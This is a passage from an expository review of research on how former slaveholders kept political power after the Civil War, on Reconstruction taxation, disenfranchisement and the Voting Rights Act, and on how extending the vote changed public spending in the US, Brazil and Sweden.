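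About 54 per cent of the Texas legislators traced in census records came from slaveholding families, although only about 28 per cent of Texan families had owned slaves in 1860. During the war nearly all members came from such families. The share fell sharply in the legislature elected in 1869, when federal authorities protected Black voters, but it never went below 30 per cent. It returned to around 60 per cent when the Democrats regained control in 1873, then declined by only 0.3 percentage points a year, to about half in the late 1890s. The share from families that had owned twenty or more slaves hardly declined. These were less than 3 per cent of Texan families in 1860, but 11.5 per cent of legislators in 1900 came from them.

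Bellani and colleagues point out that former slaveholders did not have to rely on informal influence, because they also held seats in legislatures, which gave them de jure power. The records do not show how they won those seats, but land may have helped. In counties where the share of men who kept a place among the largest landowners through the 1860s was 5 percentage points higher, the share of later legislators from slaveholding families was about 6 points higher. This is a correlation, and such counties may have differed in other ways.

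Bellani and colleagues examined recorded votes in the Texas legislature to see whether members from slaveholding families supported different laws from other members. On the main Reconstruction bills of the early 1870s, members from slaveholding families were 26 percentage points less likely to vote for the Republican programme. Party and race accounted for most of this gap. Among members of the same party and race, it shrank to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, but for families with ten or more slaves it was still 11 points. In 1899, members whose families had owned at least twenty slaves were 37 points more likely to support a poll tax as a condition of voting, though the size of this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 94 votes. Still, legislators from the largest slaveholding families do seem to have voted differently from their colleagues.

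### Committee seats in six states

Because Texas alone cannot show what would have happened if slavery had survived, Bellani, Hager and Maurer added a Northern comparison in their next study, *The Civil War Reduced Slave Owners' Economic Power but Increased Their Political Influence* (2026). They collected 13,993 records from 1850 to 1880, each for one legislator in one legislature, from Alabama, Florida, Virginia, Kentucky, New York and Wisconsin. They define the elite as members from slaveholding families in the four slave states and, in New York and Wisconsin, as members whose families were in the top quarter of their state for real estate wealth.

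According to Bellani and colleagues' summary for ProMarket, the elite usually made up 60 to 80 per cent of members in both regions. The Southern share dropped briefly in the late 1860s and recovered in the early 1870s. These shares cover only the 7,778 records that Bellani and colleagues could match to the 1850 or 1860 census, a little over half of the total. If slaveholding families were easier to match than poor ones, the true Southern share was lower. But this bias would probably have been similar before and after the war, so it does less to weaken the conclusion that the share changed little.

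Bellani and colleagues also claim that former slaveholders became more influential after losing their slaves. The researchers measure influence by the number of committees a member sat on, which they could establish for 7,054 records and which averaged five. Before the war, Southern members from slaveholding families had about as many committee seats as their colleagues. Relative to that starting point, they gained 1.9 more seats than their colleagues during the war and 1.2 more after abolition. The researchers conclude that the elite responded to economic loss by tightening its hold on formal institutions.

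The evidence for this is considerably weaker than the evidence that slaveholding families kept their seats. Rich Northern members also gained after 1865, by 0.665 committees:

| Gain in committee seats relative to other members | Slave states | New York and Wisconsin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| War years, 1861–65 | 1.900 (0.534) | 0.369 (0.379) | 1.53 (0.65) |
| After abolition | 1.218 (0.434) | 0.665 (0.317) | 0.55 (0.54) |

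The figures in brackets are standard errors, and the margin of error is roughly twice as large. The difference between the regions after abolition could therefore be anything from half a committee in the North's favour to 1.6 committees in the South's. The margins may be too narrow, because Bellani and colleagues treat each record as separate evidence, although many members served repeatedly and probably had similar numbers of seats each time. They allowed for this in the Texas study.

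Rich Northern members had 0.6 fewer seats than their colleagues before the war and about the same number afterwards, whereas former slaveholders went from about the same number as their colleagues to about one more. Bellani and colleagues could reasonably reply that the Northern gain was catching up, but this does not make the estimated difference between the two gains any more precise.

The timing also fits their explanation poorly. If slaveholders sought committee seats to make up for the loss of their slaves, the gain should have come mostly after 1865. But the regions differed most clearly during the war, before slavery had legally ended, and the gain was smaller afterward. The war itself may explain the data better, for example through who stayed in the legislature and who went to fight.

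The Southern result could also depend heavily on Kentucky, and Bellani and colleagues give no estimate without it. Kentucky allowed slavery but stayed in the Union, so the Reconstruction Act of 1867 did not apply to it. It supplies 638 of the 3,017 records from slave states, and its members sat on an average of 9.4 committees, compared with 4.0 to 5.6 in the other three. The main method also matched only 53 per cent of Kentucky records to committee lists. When the researchers repeated the matching with a language model, they matched 99 per cent and found similar Southern gains of 1.6 and 1.1 seats, so missed committee matches are probably not the main problem.

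Finally, counting committees treats them all as equal, even though one in the data existed only to tell a provisional governor that the legislature was ready to hear from him. Chairing a committee is a better sign of influence, and the Texas records list chairs. From 1860 on, members from slaveholding families were about 6 percentage points more likely to chair a committee. After 1873 the gap was 5 points, which is within the margin of error.

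## What county and state comparisons show about Black voting rights in the South

Former slaveholders kept a large share of legislative seats after the Civil War, but freed people may still have benefited from the vote. A better way to test this is to see whether taxes, schools and Black property ownership changed where Black men could actually vote, and changed back when they lost the vote. The South suits this test unusually well because Black Southerners gained the vote, lost it and regained it within a century.

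### From the Reconstruction Act to the Voting Rights Act

Congress passed the first Reconstruction Act in March 1867 over President Andrew Johnson's veto. It required ten former Confederate states to write new constitutions that let Black men vote. About 20,000 soldiers occupied these states at first, and the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency to help former slaves, opened offices across the region. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying the vote because of race. Well over a thousand Black men held public office during these years.

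Federal protection then weakened in stages. In 1872 Congress restored political rights to most former Confederates, and the Freedmen's Bureau closed. In 1873, after a disputed local election, armed white men attacked the Black men holding the courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana, and killed dozens, perhaps more than a hundred. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the few convictions that followed, which left federal prosecutors with little power over such attacks. The settlement of that year's contested presidential election limited the role of the remaining federal troops.

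Black men still voted in substantial numbers into the 1890s. Between about 1890 and 1908, Southern states adopted constitutions and voting laws that excluded most of them, along with many poor white men. Most Black Southerners could not vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

### Taxes and schools while the army was there

Before the Civil War, Southern governments taxed little and ran few public schools. Reconstruction governments funded more schools, largely through county property taxes, which fell most heavily on landowners. County taxes are therefore a reasonable measure of whether the new Black voters were getting anything from the old elite.

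*Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation* (Chacón and Jensen 2019) compares counties that the army occupied with similar counties that it did not. It uses a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that taxes in occupied counties rise by 60 cents a head where most people are Black and by 20 cents where most are white, a gap of 40 cents. In unoccupied counties, the rises are 25 and 15 cents, a gap of 10. The triple difference is 30 cents. Black men had the legal right to vote in both kinds of county, so this figure shows how much more that right raised taxes when soldiers were there to enforce it.

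Chacón and Jensen found that occupied counties with larger Black populations levied higher taxes, and that taxes there fell further after the troops left. The fall makes the result more convincing, because the difference should have persisted if the army had simply chosen counties that were richer or friendlier to taxation. Occupied counties were also more likely to elect Black politicians and had fewer political murders by white supremacist groups. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the army would have lowered φ, the power that landowners get for each unit they spend on intimidation. The rise in taxes is hard to reconcile with invariance, under which landowners would have fully offset the vote even while the troops were present.

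In *Black Officeholders and Spending on Public Goods* (2020), the economist Trevon Logan matched Black officials to the counties they served and found that each additional official was associated with $0.09 more in county tax per person in 1870. But counties that elected Black officials may have wanted higher taxes anyway, or may have met more resistance to them. Logan therefore used the number of free Black people in each county in 1860 to estimate the officials' effect. A disproportionate share of Black officials had been free before the war, so counties with more free Black residents tended to have more Black officials later, for reasons he argues were unrelated to local views on taxation. With this method, he estimated that each additional official raised county tax by about $0.20 per person, more than a labourer earned in an hour.

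The smaller estimate is probably safer. The larger one, $0.20 per official, is valid only if free Black residents affected taxes solely by supplying officials. But they also tended to have more schooling and property than newly freed people, which could have affected taxes in other ways. Counties with any Black officials averaged more than four, so at $0.20 each their taxes would have been over 80 cents higher than in other counties. The actual gap was 60 cents ($1.56 against $0.96), and counties with Black officials were richer to begin with. Even the smaller estimate is large for the time. White South Carolinians organized a Taxpayers' Convention in 1874 to protest a rise of $0.38 per person.

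Black officials mostly agreed on wanting public schools and a wider distribution of land, and the taxes helped much more with schools than with land. Logan estimates that a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the number of Black officials in a county put another 34 Black children and 125 white children in school. He also links the same increase to about 3 per cent higher literacy among Black men in 1900.

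The officials hoped that taxing unimproved land would lead large owners to sell it. Instead, counties with higher taxes in 1870 had fewer farms in 1880. The estates did not break up, but tenancy increased as a share of rented farms, which probably gave some families more independence than sharecropping.

### How landowners and their allies got the taxes down

Logan's *Do Black Politicians Matter?* (2020) reports that by 1880 taxes had fallen to $0.89 per person in counties where Black officials had served, while in other counties they had barely risen, from $0.96 to $0.98. It concludes that the effect of Black politicians on taxes disappeared entirely once they were out of office.

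Violence against Black officials was greater where the reform had cost taxpayers more, which suggests that the old elite was offsetting a real shift in power. Attackers targeted more than one in ten Black officials. Each additional dollar of county tax per person in 1870 raised the likelihood of an attack on a Black politician by more than 25 per cent. Logan later found that taxes fell most where attacks had taken place. The attacks did not follow the pattern of lynchings, which suggests that their purpose was more specific. The counties with high taxes may also have been those where Black voters were best organized, so it is harder to tell whether the attackers were reacting to the taxes or to the organization behind them.

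Federal help could provoke a backlash. Chyn, Haggag and Stuart (2024) followed counties with Freedmen's Bureau offices and found that the Democrats, the party that had defended slavery, at first lost vote share there, but the effect faded as federal oversight weakened. Racial backlash also emerged quickly in these counties. This seems to conflict with Chacón and Jensen's finding of fewer political murders under occupation. One possible explanation is that Bureau offices brought agents and teachers rather than soldiers who could stop an attack, and were often in different places from garrisons.

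Once back in power, Democrats also made taxes harder to collect. Alabama's landowners wrote a limit on school taxes into the state constitution in 1875. Other states let the governor appoint members of local boards that voters had previously elected, and Virginia's governor promised planters that he would not enforce the property tax that paid for schools. Across the South, spending per pupil fell by about 60 per cent between 1871 and 1880, and the school term shrank by a fifth.

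In *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020), Suryanarayan and White found that counties where slavery had been more widespread had higher taxes per person during Reconstruction, but lower taxes and weaker administrations afterwards. Weakening the administration protects landowners for longer than a tax cut does, since a later government that wanted to tax land would first have to find people able to assess it.

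Suryanarayan and White also help explain why poorer white Southerners went along with this. In counties where many people had been enslaved, greater inequality among white people went with lower taxes and weaker administration after Reconstruction. Standard theory predicts higher taxes where inequality is greater, because poor voters will want to tax the rich. Suryanarayan and White interpret their finding as evidence that the rich offered poorer whites an alliance to protect their racial status, and got low taxes out of it. This is an inference, because the census does not record motives. Logan's school figures do show how much some poor white families gave up, since many of the children whom the taxes had put in school were white.

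### Gains that survived the loss of the vote

People kept the education they had received even if taxes later fell. Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (*Was freedom road a dead end?*, 2026) asked whether Black Southerners stayed better off in places where the federal government had enforced Reconstruction more strongly. They measured enforcement by whether a county had a Freedmen's Bureau office and how many troops could readily reach it, which depended on the size of nearby garrisons, how long they stayed, whether they had cavalry and where the railways ran.

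They found more Black children in school in 1880 in counties with a stronger federal presence. In 1900, more than twenty years after Reconstruction, Black farmers there were more likely to own their farms and less likely to be sharecroppers. More Black men worked in skilled or professional occupations. An earlier version, Frieden, Grossman and Lowery's 2024 draft of *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?*, gives the sizes of these effects, some of which may have changed before publication:

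| Difference between counties | Black children in school, 1880 | Black farmers who owned their farms, 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.7% | 33.7% |
| Republican vote in 1876 higher by 20 points | +2.2 points | +5.1 points |
| 100 more troops within reach | +0.8 points | +4.4 points |
| Land better suited to cotton (one standard deviation) | −1.4 points | −4.7 points |

A Bureau office went with another 2.0 points of school attendance, but its link with farm ownership was too weak to distinguish from chance.

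Frieden and colleagues think the most likely route was political. Black voters helped elect Republicans, who raised property taxes that paid for schools. The schooling later helped people get better jobs and buy land. By 1888 the South had 15,000 Black schoolteachers, more than half of them trained at colleges the Bureau had founded.

The weak point of this comparison is that the army put its garrisons in towns and near railways, where Black workers might have done better anyway. Frieden and colleagues control for how urban each county was, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other differences. Their measure of farm ownership also begins only in 1900, so they cannot show that the gap opened during Reconstruction. They do have good reason to think it did, because nearly all freed people started with almost no property.

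Black political participation and federal presence had weaker effects in cotton regions, where planters usually kept their land and rented it to sharecroppers who depended on them for work, housing and often credit. Rice and sugar workers had more bargaining power. On sugar plantations, for example, a strike at harvest could ruin the whole crop. Frieden and colleagues write in *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South*, a summary that the World Policy Conference republished, that in some of their analyses being in a cotton region cancelled the effects of participation and federal presence altogether.

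### Five ways to take away a vote

The Fifteenth Amendment prevented states from explicitly excluding Black voters, so Democrats had to use other means, beginning with violence. White groups killed and threatened officials and intimidated voters before elections. A third of the race riots of 1873 took place in the week before a local election. Black turnout fell by more than 20 per cent between the late 1860s and the 1880s. Violence was effective, but it was risky while federal troops or prosecutors might respond, and white supremacists had to keep it up from one election to the next.

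Fraud was safer, and officials could stuff ballot boxes, lose them or report whatever count they wanted. In heavily Black cotton counties, landowners could deliver huge Democratic majorities. In 1882, South Carolina adopted a method halfway between fraud and law by requiring a separate ballot box for each office. A voter who could not read the labels was likely to put his ballot in the wrong box, and officials would discard it.

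The poll tax was a fee for voting, typically one or two dollars a year, due months before the election. Under Alabama's constitution of 1901 it was $1.50 a year, and unpaid years accumulated up to $36. Even at 20 cents an hour, which was more than a labourer earned around 1870, $36 was 180 hours of pay. Sharecroppers often had no cash until the harvest. The tax therefore excluded many poor white men too.

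Literacy tests gave discretion to the officials who ran them. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required a voter to read a section of the state constitution or, if he could not read, to understand it when the registrar read it aloud. The registrar decided what counted as understanding, so he could pass an illiterate white farmer and fail a Black teacher. Some states also adopted grandfather clauses. Louisiana's 1898 clause exempted men who could have voted at the start of 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. The Supreme Court ruled against such clauses in 1915.

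Finally, the white primary shut Black voters out of the only election that still mattered. Once the Republicans could no longer win, the Democratic nominee was sure to take office. The Democratic Party let only white voters help choose its nominee, and defended the rule as the internal business of a private association. Black men who had paid the poll tax and passed the literacy test could vote in November, after the result was settled. The Supreme Court did not end the practice until 1944.

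Alabama is the clearest case of de facto power changing the formal rules. The state ratified its 1901 constitution only because counties where most people were Black reported enormous majorities for it. Most voters in the rest of the state rejected it. The reported majorities implied that Black men had voted overwhelmingly to disenfranchise themselves, which points to fraud. Landowners thus used their control over the count to secure a constitution that made such fraud largely unnecessary in later elections.

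### What the laws added to the violence

The new laws might have changed little if violence and fraud had already kept most Black men from voting. The political scientist V. O. Key took roughly this view in *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), arguing that the laws mainly formalized what Democrats had already achieved by other means. The historian J. Morgan Kousser disagreed in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974). He used election returns to estimate how Black and white men had voted, and found that turnout fell sharply after states passed the laws. He argued that wealthier Democrats from the plantation counties had led the campaign for the laws, and that its targets included poor white opponents.

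In their 2012 paper *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name*, Daniel Jones, Werner Troesken and Randall Walsh found that informal suppression had already reduced Black political participation after Reconstruction. The disenfranchisement laws may still have had a substantial effect, since many Black men were still voting in the 1890s. Turnout figures for the South as a whole cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of informal suppression, because violence, fraud and legislation were all reducing Black turnout.

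Another 2012 paper, Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum US South*, gets closer to an answer by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Suppose one state adopted a poll tax in 1890 and its neighbour adopted one in 1902. Two counties a few miles apart probably had similar crops, prices and violence throughout, so if turnout fell only in the first state's county in the 1890s, the tax is the most likely reason. Naidu found that poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered total turnout by between 8 and 22 per cent. These estimates measure the laws' effect beyond that of earlier violence. They could still mislead if the states that acted first were also increasing fraud or intimidation at the time.

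Disenfranchisement laws also affected schools and farmland. In counties subject to the laws, the number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by between 10 and 23 per cent, while white schools were not significantly affected. Farmland became about 3.5 per cent more valuable even though the Black population fell by 4 per cent. Losing workers normally makes farmland less valuable, because the remaining workers can ask for higher pay. Naidu interprets this as evidence that landowners gained from disenfranchisement at the expense of Black workers, whose loss he estimates at 15 per cent or more of their annual income. This estimate depends on his economic model, so it is less certain than the changes in turnout and teaching.

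These results give some idea of what landowners stood to gain from controlling politics, the quantity R in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They also explain why it was worth securing that gain by law. A landowner who relies on bribes or gunmen has to pay again before every election, while a poll tax costs him little once it is in force and also brings in revenue.

In *The persistence of de facto power*, Philipp Ager (2013) tried to measure the planters' de facto power directly, using the personal wealth of the richest planters in each county before the Civil War. Counties with richer planters did worse economically in the decades after the war, and still did worse after the Second World War. Ager thinks the likely reason is that planters did not support mass schooling, since a plantation economy needed cheap labour with few skills. During Reconstruction, land prices and plantation crops also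 held up better in the counties where planters had been richest. His findings agree with the fall in Black teaching that Naidu measured, but they are weaker evidence about cause. The richest planters lived where the soil was best for cotton, and such counties might have fallen behind under any political system once cotton became less profitable.

### When the vote came back

The Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests in the places it covered and sent federal officials to register voters there. It also required those places to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any voting rule. Preclearance was a response to the experience of the 1890s, when states that lost one method of excluding voters could adopt another before a court had ruled on it.

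Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied the end of literacy tests in *Valuing the Vote* (2014). They used the same triple-difference method as Chacón and Jensen, comparing counties with larger and smaller Black populations, in Southern states with and without literacy tests, before and after 1965. Where the Voting Rights Act removed a test, turnout and state funding both rose more in counties with larger Black populations. The opposite had happened after the troops left. State politicians seem to have directed money towards people whose votes they now needed, although many other things changed in the South over the same twenty years, including school desegregation and new federal programmes. Such changes would bias the result only if they favoured heavily Black counties more in states that had used literacy tests than in the other Southern states.

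Black Southerners also returned to local office. In *Race, Representation, and Local Governments in the US South* (2023), Andrea Bernini, Giovanni Facchini and Cecilia Testa used records of Black elected officials from 1962 to 1980. They found that federal intervention under the Voting Rights Act increased Black officeholding, particularly on the county commissions that control local budgets. Capital spending grew faster in covered counties that elected their commissioners by district. If a county is 40 per cent Black and people vote along racial lines, the white majority can win every seat when the whole county votes for each one. If the county is divided into districts, Black voters are likely to be a majority in some of them.

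### The Act after *Louisiana v. Callais*

The way districts are drawn can also weaken a group's votes. Consider a state with 300,000 voters, a third of them Black, and three equal districts, where voting follows racial lines. If 60,000 Black voters live in one district, they can elect their preferred candidate there. If Black voters are split evenly among the three districts, they can't elect their preferred candidate in any of them, even though all of them can vote. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act is the main federal law against this practice, which lawyers call vote dilution. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the section covered only intentional discrimination, and in 1982 Congress amended it to cover rules that result in unequal opportunity.

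The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Voting Rights Act considerably. *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, so the requirement no longer applies in practice. *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided six to three on 29 April 2026, concerned Louisiana's congressional map. The state had added a majority-Black district after a federal judge found that its previous map probably violated Section 2. The Court held that Section 2 had not required the new district, so the state lacked sufficient justification for using race and the map was unconstitutional.

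The decision also changes what challengers to a map must prove. Section 2 now imposes liability only when the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers must produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones. They must also show that party cannot explain racial differences in voting. This will often be difficult where Republicans draw the map and most Black voters are Democrats, because Republicans would usually lose a seat if the map included an additional district that Black voters could win.

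Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only deliberate discrimination, so Congress could not use its power to enforce the amendment to ban unequal results alone. He also cited great social change in the South and the risk that parties would present partisan disputes, which federal courts do not hear, as racial ones. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power", as NOTUS reported. A Stanford Law School commentary, *Bang, Bang, Bang*, argues that the decision reduces Section 2 to the constitutional ban on purposeful dilution, which would undo what Congress did in 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) says more neutrally that the decision significantly narrows the circumstances in which people can challenge a map for racial vote dilution.

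The federal bans on literacy tests and poll taxes remain in place, so the decision does not bring back the rules of the 1890s. It mostly affects how much influence a group's votes have once cast. Cascio and Washington, and Bernini and colleagues, measured the Act's benefits in decades when preclearance was in force, so their estimates cannot show how much of those benefits would survive without it.

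## What suffrage extensions did to public spending

Most suffrage extensions met less resistance than the enfranchisement of Black men in the South. Governments in Europe and the Americas gave the vote to poorer men and later to women, and usually did not take it back. Economists have looked for the effects mainly in public budgets, because governments keep good spending records and an influential theory predicts how spending will change.

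### What a poorer electorate should do

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, imagine a government that taxes everyone's earnings at a single rate and returns the money in equal payments. A person who earns less than the average gets back more than she pays, so she wants some tax. She doesn't want a rate of 100 per cent, because people work less as taxes rise, which leaves less to share out. Anyone who earns the average or more wants no tax. Since the preferred rate falls as income rises, the median voter, who is in the middle of the income ranking, decides the outcome under majority rule.

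Meltzer and Richard's own formula depends on how strongly people's work responds to taxes and payments. A simpler version assumes that a tax of 40 per cent loses a fifth of the money it would otherwise raise, a tax of 60 per cent loses three tenths, and so on. A voter's preferred rate is then

1 − (her income ÷ average income),

or zero if that is negative. Suppose a country has five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130, so the average is 50. With a tax of 40 per cent, each of them receives 16.

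| Income | Preferred tax rate | Gain or loss at a tax of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | +12 |
| 20 | 60% | +8 |
| 30 | 40% | +4 |
| 60 | 0% | −8 |
| 130 | 0% | −36 |

In a group of five people, if only the three richest can vote, the median voter earns 60 and the tax is zero, but if all five can vote, the median voter earns 30 and the tax is 40 per cent. Meltzer and Richard think much of the growth of government in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries happened this way, as countries dropped property and income requirements for voting.

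The same example shows why some extensions should have no effect. If the country first lets only its richest person vote and then adds the next two, the number of voters triples but the tax stays at zero, because the new median voter still earns more than the average. The tax would also stay the same if the country added five more voters with the same five incomes. The model also assumes that people vote freely, that officials count the votes honestly, and that whoever wins sets the tax. So extending the vote should change a budget only if the new voters want something different, their ballots count, and the body they elect controls the money. Unlike in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, landowners here cannot buy influence, so all political power is de jure.

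Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, point out that models like this one imply that most existing voters should oppose an extension. In the example, the two richest of the three voters lose from it. To explain why nineteenth-century Britain extended the vote, Lizzeri and Persico argue that politicians with a small electorate could win by doing favours for particular groups, while the growing cities went without things everyone needed. Part of the elite therefore had its own reasons to want a larger electorate.

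The evidence is weak for the model's other main prediction, that governments redistribute more when incomes are more unequal. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested it on American states from 1979 to 1991 and got different results from Meltzer and Richard. The evidence for the prediction about voting rights is stronger. For example, Husted and Kenny (1997), in *The Effect of the Expansion of the Voting Franchise*, studied 46 states from 1950 to 1988 and found that when states dropped poll taxes and literacy tests, more poor people voted and welfare spending rose sharply.

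### Women's votes in the American states

Women's suffrage roughly doubled the number of eligible voters, but in Meltzer and Richard's model it should have had little effect on spending if wives had the same incomes and interests as their husbands. A rise in spending would suggest that women wanted something different from men. In *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?*, Lott and Kenny (1999) suggest one reason is that women tended to earn less and do most of the child-rearing, so a woman who might one day have to support children alone had more to gain from public spending.

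The American states are useful for testing this because they gave women the vote at different times. Wyoming did so in 1869, and 28 other states followed before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Lott and Kenny compared the 48 contiguous states from 1870 to 1940, estimating first how much suffrage raised turnout and then how much state spending rose with the extra turnout. They found that in a typical state the share of adults who voted rose by 18 percentage points immediately and by 33 points after 45 years. State spending per person rose by 14 per cent immediately, 21 per cent after 25 years and 28 per cent after 45 years.

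The long-run figures are less reliable than the immediate one. Lott and Kenny assumed that each extra point of turnout always had the same effect on spending, so their estimated effect grows over time because turnout does. By 1940, only four states had allowed women to vote for at least 44 years. The immediate effect is modest compared with the general growth of government. State spending per person rose by 88 per cent between 1913 and 1922, and Lott and Kenny attribute about a sixth of that rise to women's suffrage.

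States that gave women the vote early may have been more favourable to public spending anyway. To check this, Lott and Kenny looked separately at the 12 states that neither adopted women's suffrage themselves nor voted for the Nineteenth Amendment. If a progressive political climate were the cause, spending should have risen only in the other 36 states. It rose more in the 12, so Lott and Kenny conclude that the vote itself was responsible.

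Lott and Kenny's estimates imply that spending rose immediately by about 33 per cent in the unwilling states for the typical gain in turnout, but by only 8 per cent in the others, where the margin of error runs from a small fall to a rise of about 20 per cent. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the 12 unwilling states, which all changed their voting rules in 1920. Ten of them were former slave states, whose governments may have grown quickly in the 1920s for other reasons, such as road building. Lott and Kenny's evidence from Congress is less open to this objection, because House members voted more liberally after women gained the vote, by similar amounts in both groups of states.

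Although total state spending rose, Lott and Kenny found no significant effect on spending for schools, social services or roads. One likely reason is that local governments paid for most of what women are thought to have wanted, so women had more to gain from influencing their town or county than their state. In 1927, state governments spent about $16 per person on education and local governments about $152, in 1996 dollars.

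Women's suffrage did have large effects on local budgets. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) found that local public health spending rose suddenly after states gave women the vote. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) report that earlier research found a 36 per cent rise in health spending. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns to teach household hygiene. According to Miller, child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

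The only deaths that fell were from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent. This makes the result more convincing, because rising incomes or better hospitals would probably have reduced other deaths too. Women's charities had promoted hygiene before women could vote, however, so places with strong women's organizations might have improved anyway. Their work is a weaker explanation for sudden changes right after suffrage laws. Miller now provides a corrected version of the mortality data alongside the original, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures.

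Abrams and Settle (1999) estimate that giving Swiss women the vote in 1971 also raised social welfare spending, by 28 per cent. But women gained the national vote everywhere at once, while many rich countries were expanding their welfare states, so the effect of the vote is harder to separate from that of the period.

Some of the early gains in the United States did not last (Morgan-Collins 2018). In 1921, for example, Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded care for mothers and infants, but it let the programme lapse in 1929. A common explanation is that politicians at first expected women to vote as a bloc and lost interest when they did not. If so, part of the early effect came from politicians' fear of how women might vote. This fits poorly with the steadily growing effect that Lott and Kenny found, although they studied state budgets and Sheppard–Towner was a federal programme.

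### The right to vote and a ballot that counts

The Nineteenth Amendment gave Black and white women in the South the same right to vote, but officials could exclude Black women with the poll taxes and literacy tests that had excluded Black men. In *Municipal Housekeeping*, Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the amendment. White schools gained far more than Black schools, so women's suffrage worsened racial inequality in school spending. Carruthers and Wanamaker conclude that it also substantially delayed the later progress of Black Southerners in education.

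This adds to Naidu's evidence that Black schools lost teachers when Black men lost the vote. Extending the vote to one group can leave people without a vote worse off, at least relative to others, because politicians have more reason to serve the new voters but the same limited budget.

Brazil was the opposite case, since people already had the right to vote but many could not use it effectively. Before the late 1990s, voters in legislative elections had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many people with little schooling made mistakes or left the ballot blank, so their votes were not counted. Such a ballot works much like a literacy test, even if nobody designed it as one. Electronic machines later let voters type a number and see the candidate's photograph before confirming.

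In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above and below this threshold and found far fewer blank and spoiled ballots in those that used the machines. In an earlier version (2010), Fujiwara estimated that the machines in effect enfranchised about 11 per cent of the electorate, and that voters then elected more state legislators with little education.

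State governments control much of the health budget, so Fujiwara also needed to compare whole states, using a method described in the course slides *Lecture 8 Voting III*. Suppose 80 per cent of voters in state A and 20 per cent in state B used machines in 1998, and everyone in both states used them in 2002. If the machines raise health spending, it should grow faster in A between 1994 and 1998 and in B between 1998 and 2002. If A's spending were growing faster for an unrelated reason, such as larger cities, it would probably have grown faster in both periods.

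Fujiwara found the expected shift in spending towards health care after Brazil introduced electronic voting machines. Less educated mothers also made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies. *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017), a post on Oxfam's From Poverty to Power blog, puts the rise in health spending at a third. The spending comparison covers only 27 states, including the federal district, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of spoiled ballots, although the effects on mothers and babies support it. *Voting Technology, Franchise Extension, and the Political Budget Cycle*, by Cedric Antunes, also finds that health spending rose, but with peaks as elections approached. Politicians may therefore have timed the spending partly to impress the new voters.

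*Free or fair elections?* (2020) is more sceptical. It finds that electronic voting machines made it harder for officials to falsify the count, but may have made it more attractive to have people vote more than once. The number of registered voters grew faster in municipalities with electronic voting, which could be a sign of repeat voting. This evidence is indirect, since people might also register because voting has become easier. The paper also finds that enfranchising poorer voters does not necessarily raise public spending, and concludes that elections need to be fair as well as open. Its findings are a reason not to expect the same results wherever a government introduces voting machines.

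### Town meetings in Sweden

Swedish local government shows that people with equal votes can still have unequal influence. Until the end of the First World War, richer taxpayers had more votes than poorer ones in Swedish local elections. Universal and equal suffrage ended this. Some local governments then used direct democracy, making decisions at meetings open to all voters, while others had elected councils. The law required a council above a certain population, and smaller places could choose either system.

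*Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2014) uses this rule to compare the two systems between 1919 and 1938. Some places below the threshold also had councils, so the difference in spending across the threshold does not directly measure the effect of having a council. Suppose that 40 per cent of places just below the threshold have councils and all places just above it do, while average welfare spending rises from 10 to 13 kronor per person. The share with councils rises by 60 percentage points, so the 3 extra kronor imply that a council adds about 5 kronor per person (3 divided by 0.6).

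Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom found that direct democracies spent 40 to 60 per cent less on public welfare than representative ones. They interpret this as a sign that the local elite could use its de facto power more easily in a meeting, even though citizens in a direct democracy have more de jure power because they can vote on each decision. A farmhand might have to argue for higher poor relief in front of his employer at a meeting, whereas he could vote for a council candidate without saying anything in public.

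Poor people had the same voting rights under both systems, so this is unusually good evidence that how people vote can matter as much as who may vote. The evidence applies most directly to fairly small places near the threshold. It cannot show which feature of the meetings mattered most, since low attendance, public voting and the chairman's control of the agenda could each have helped the elite.

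### When new voters want to spend less

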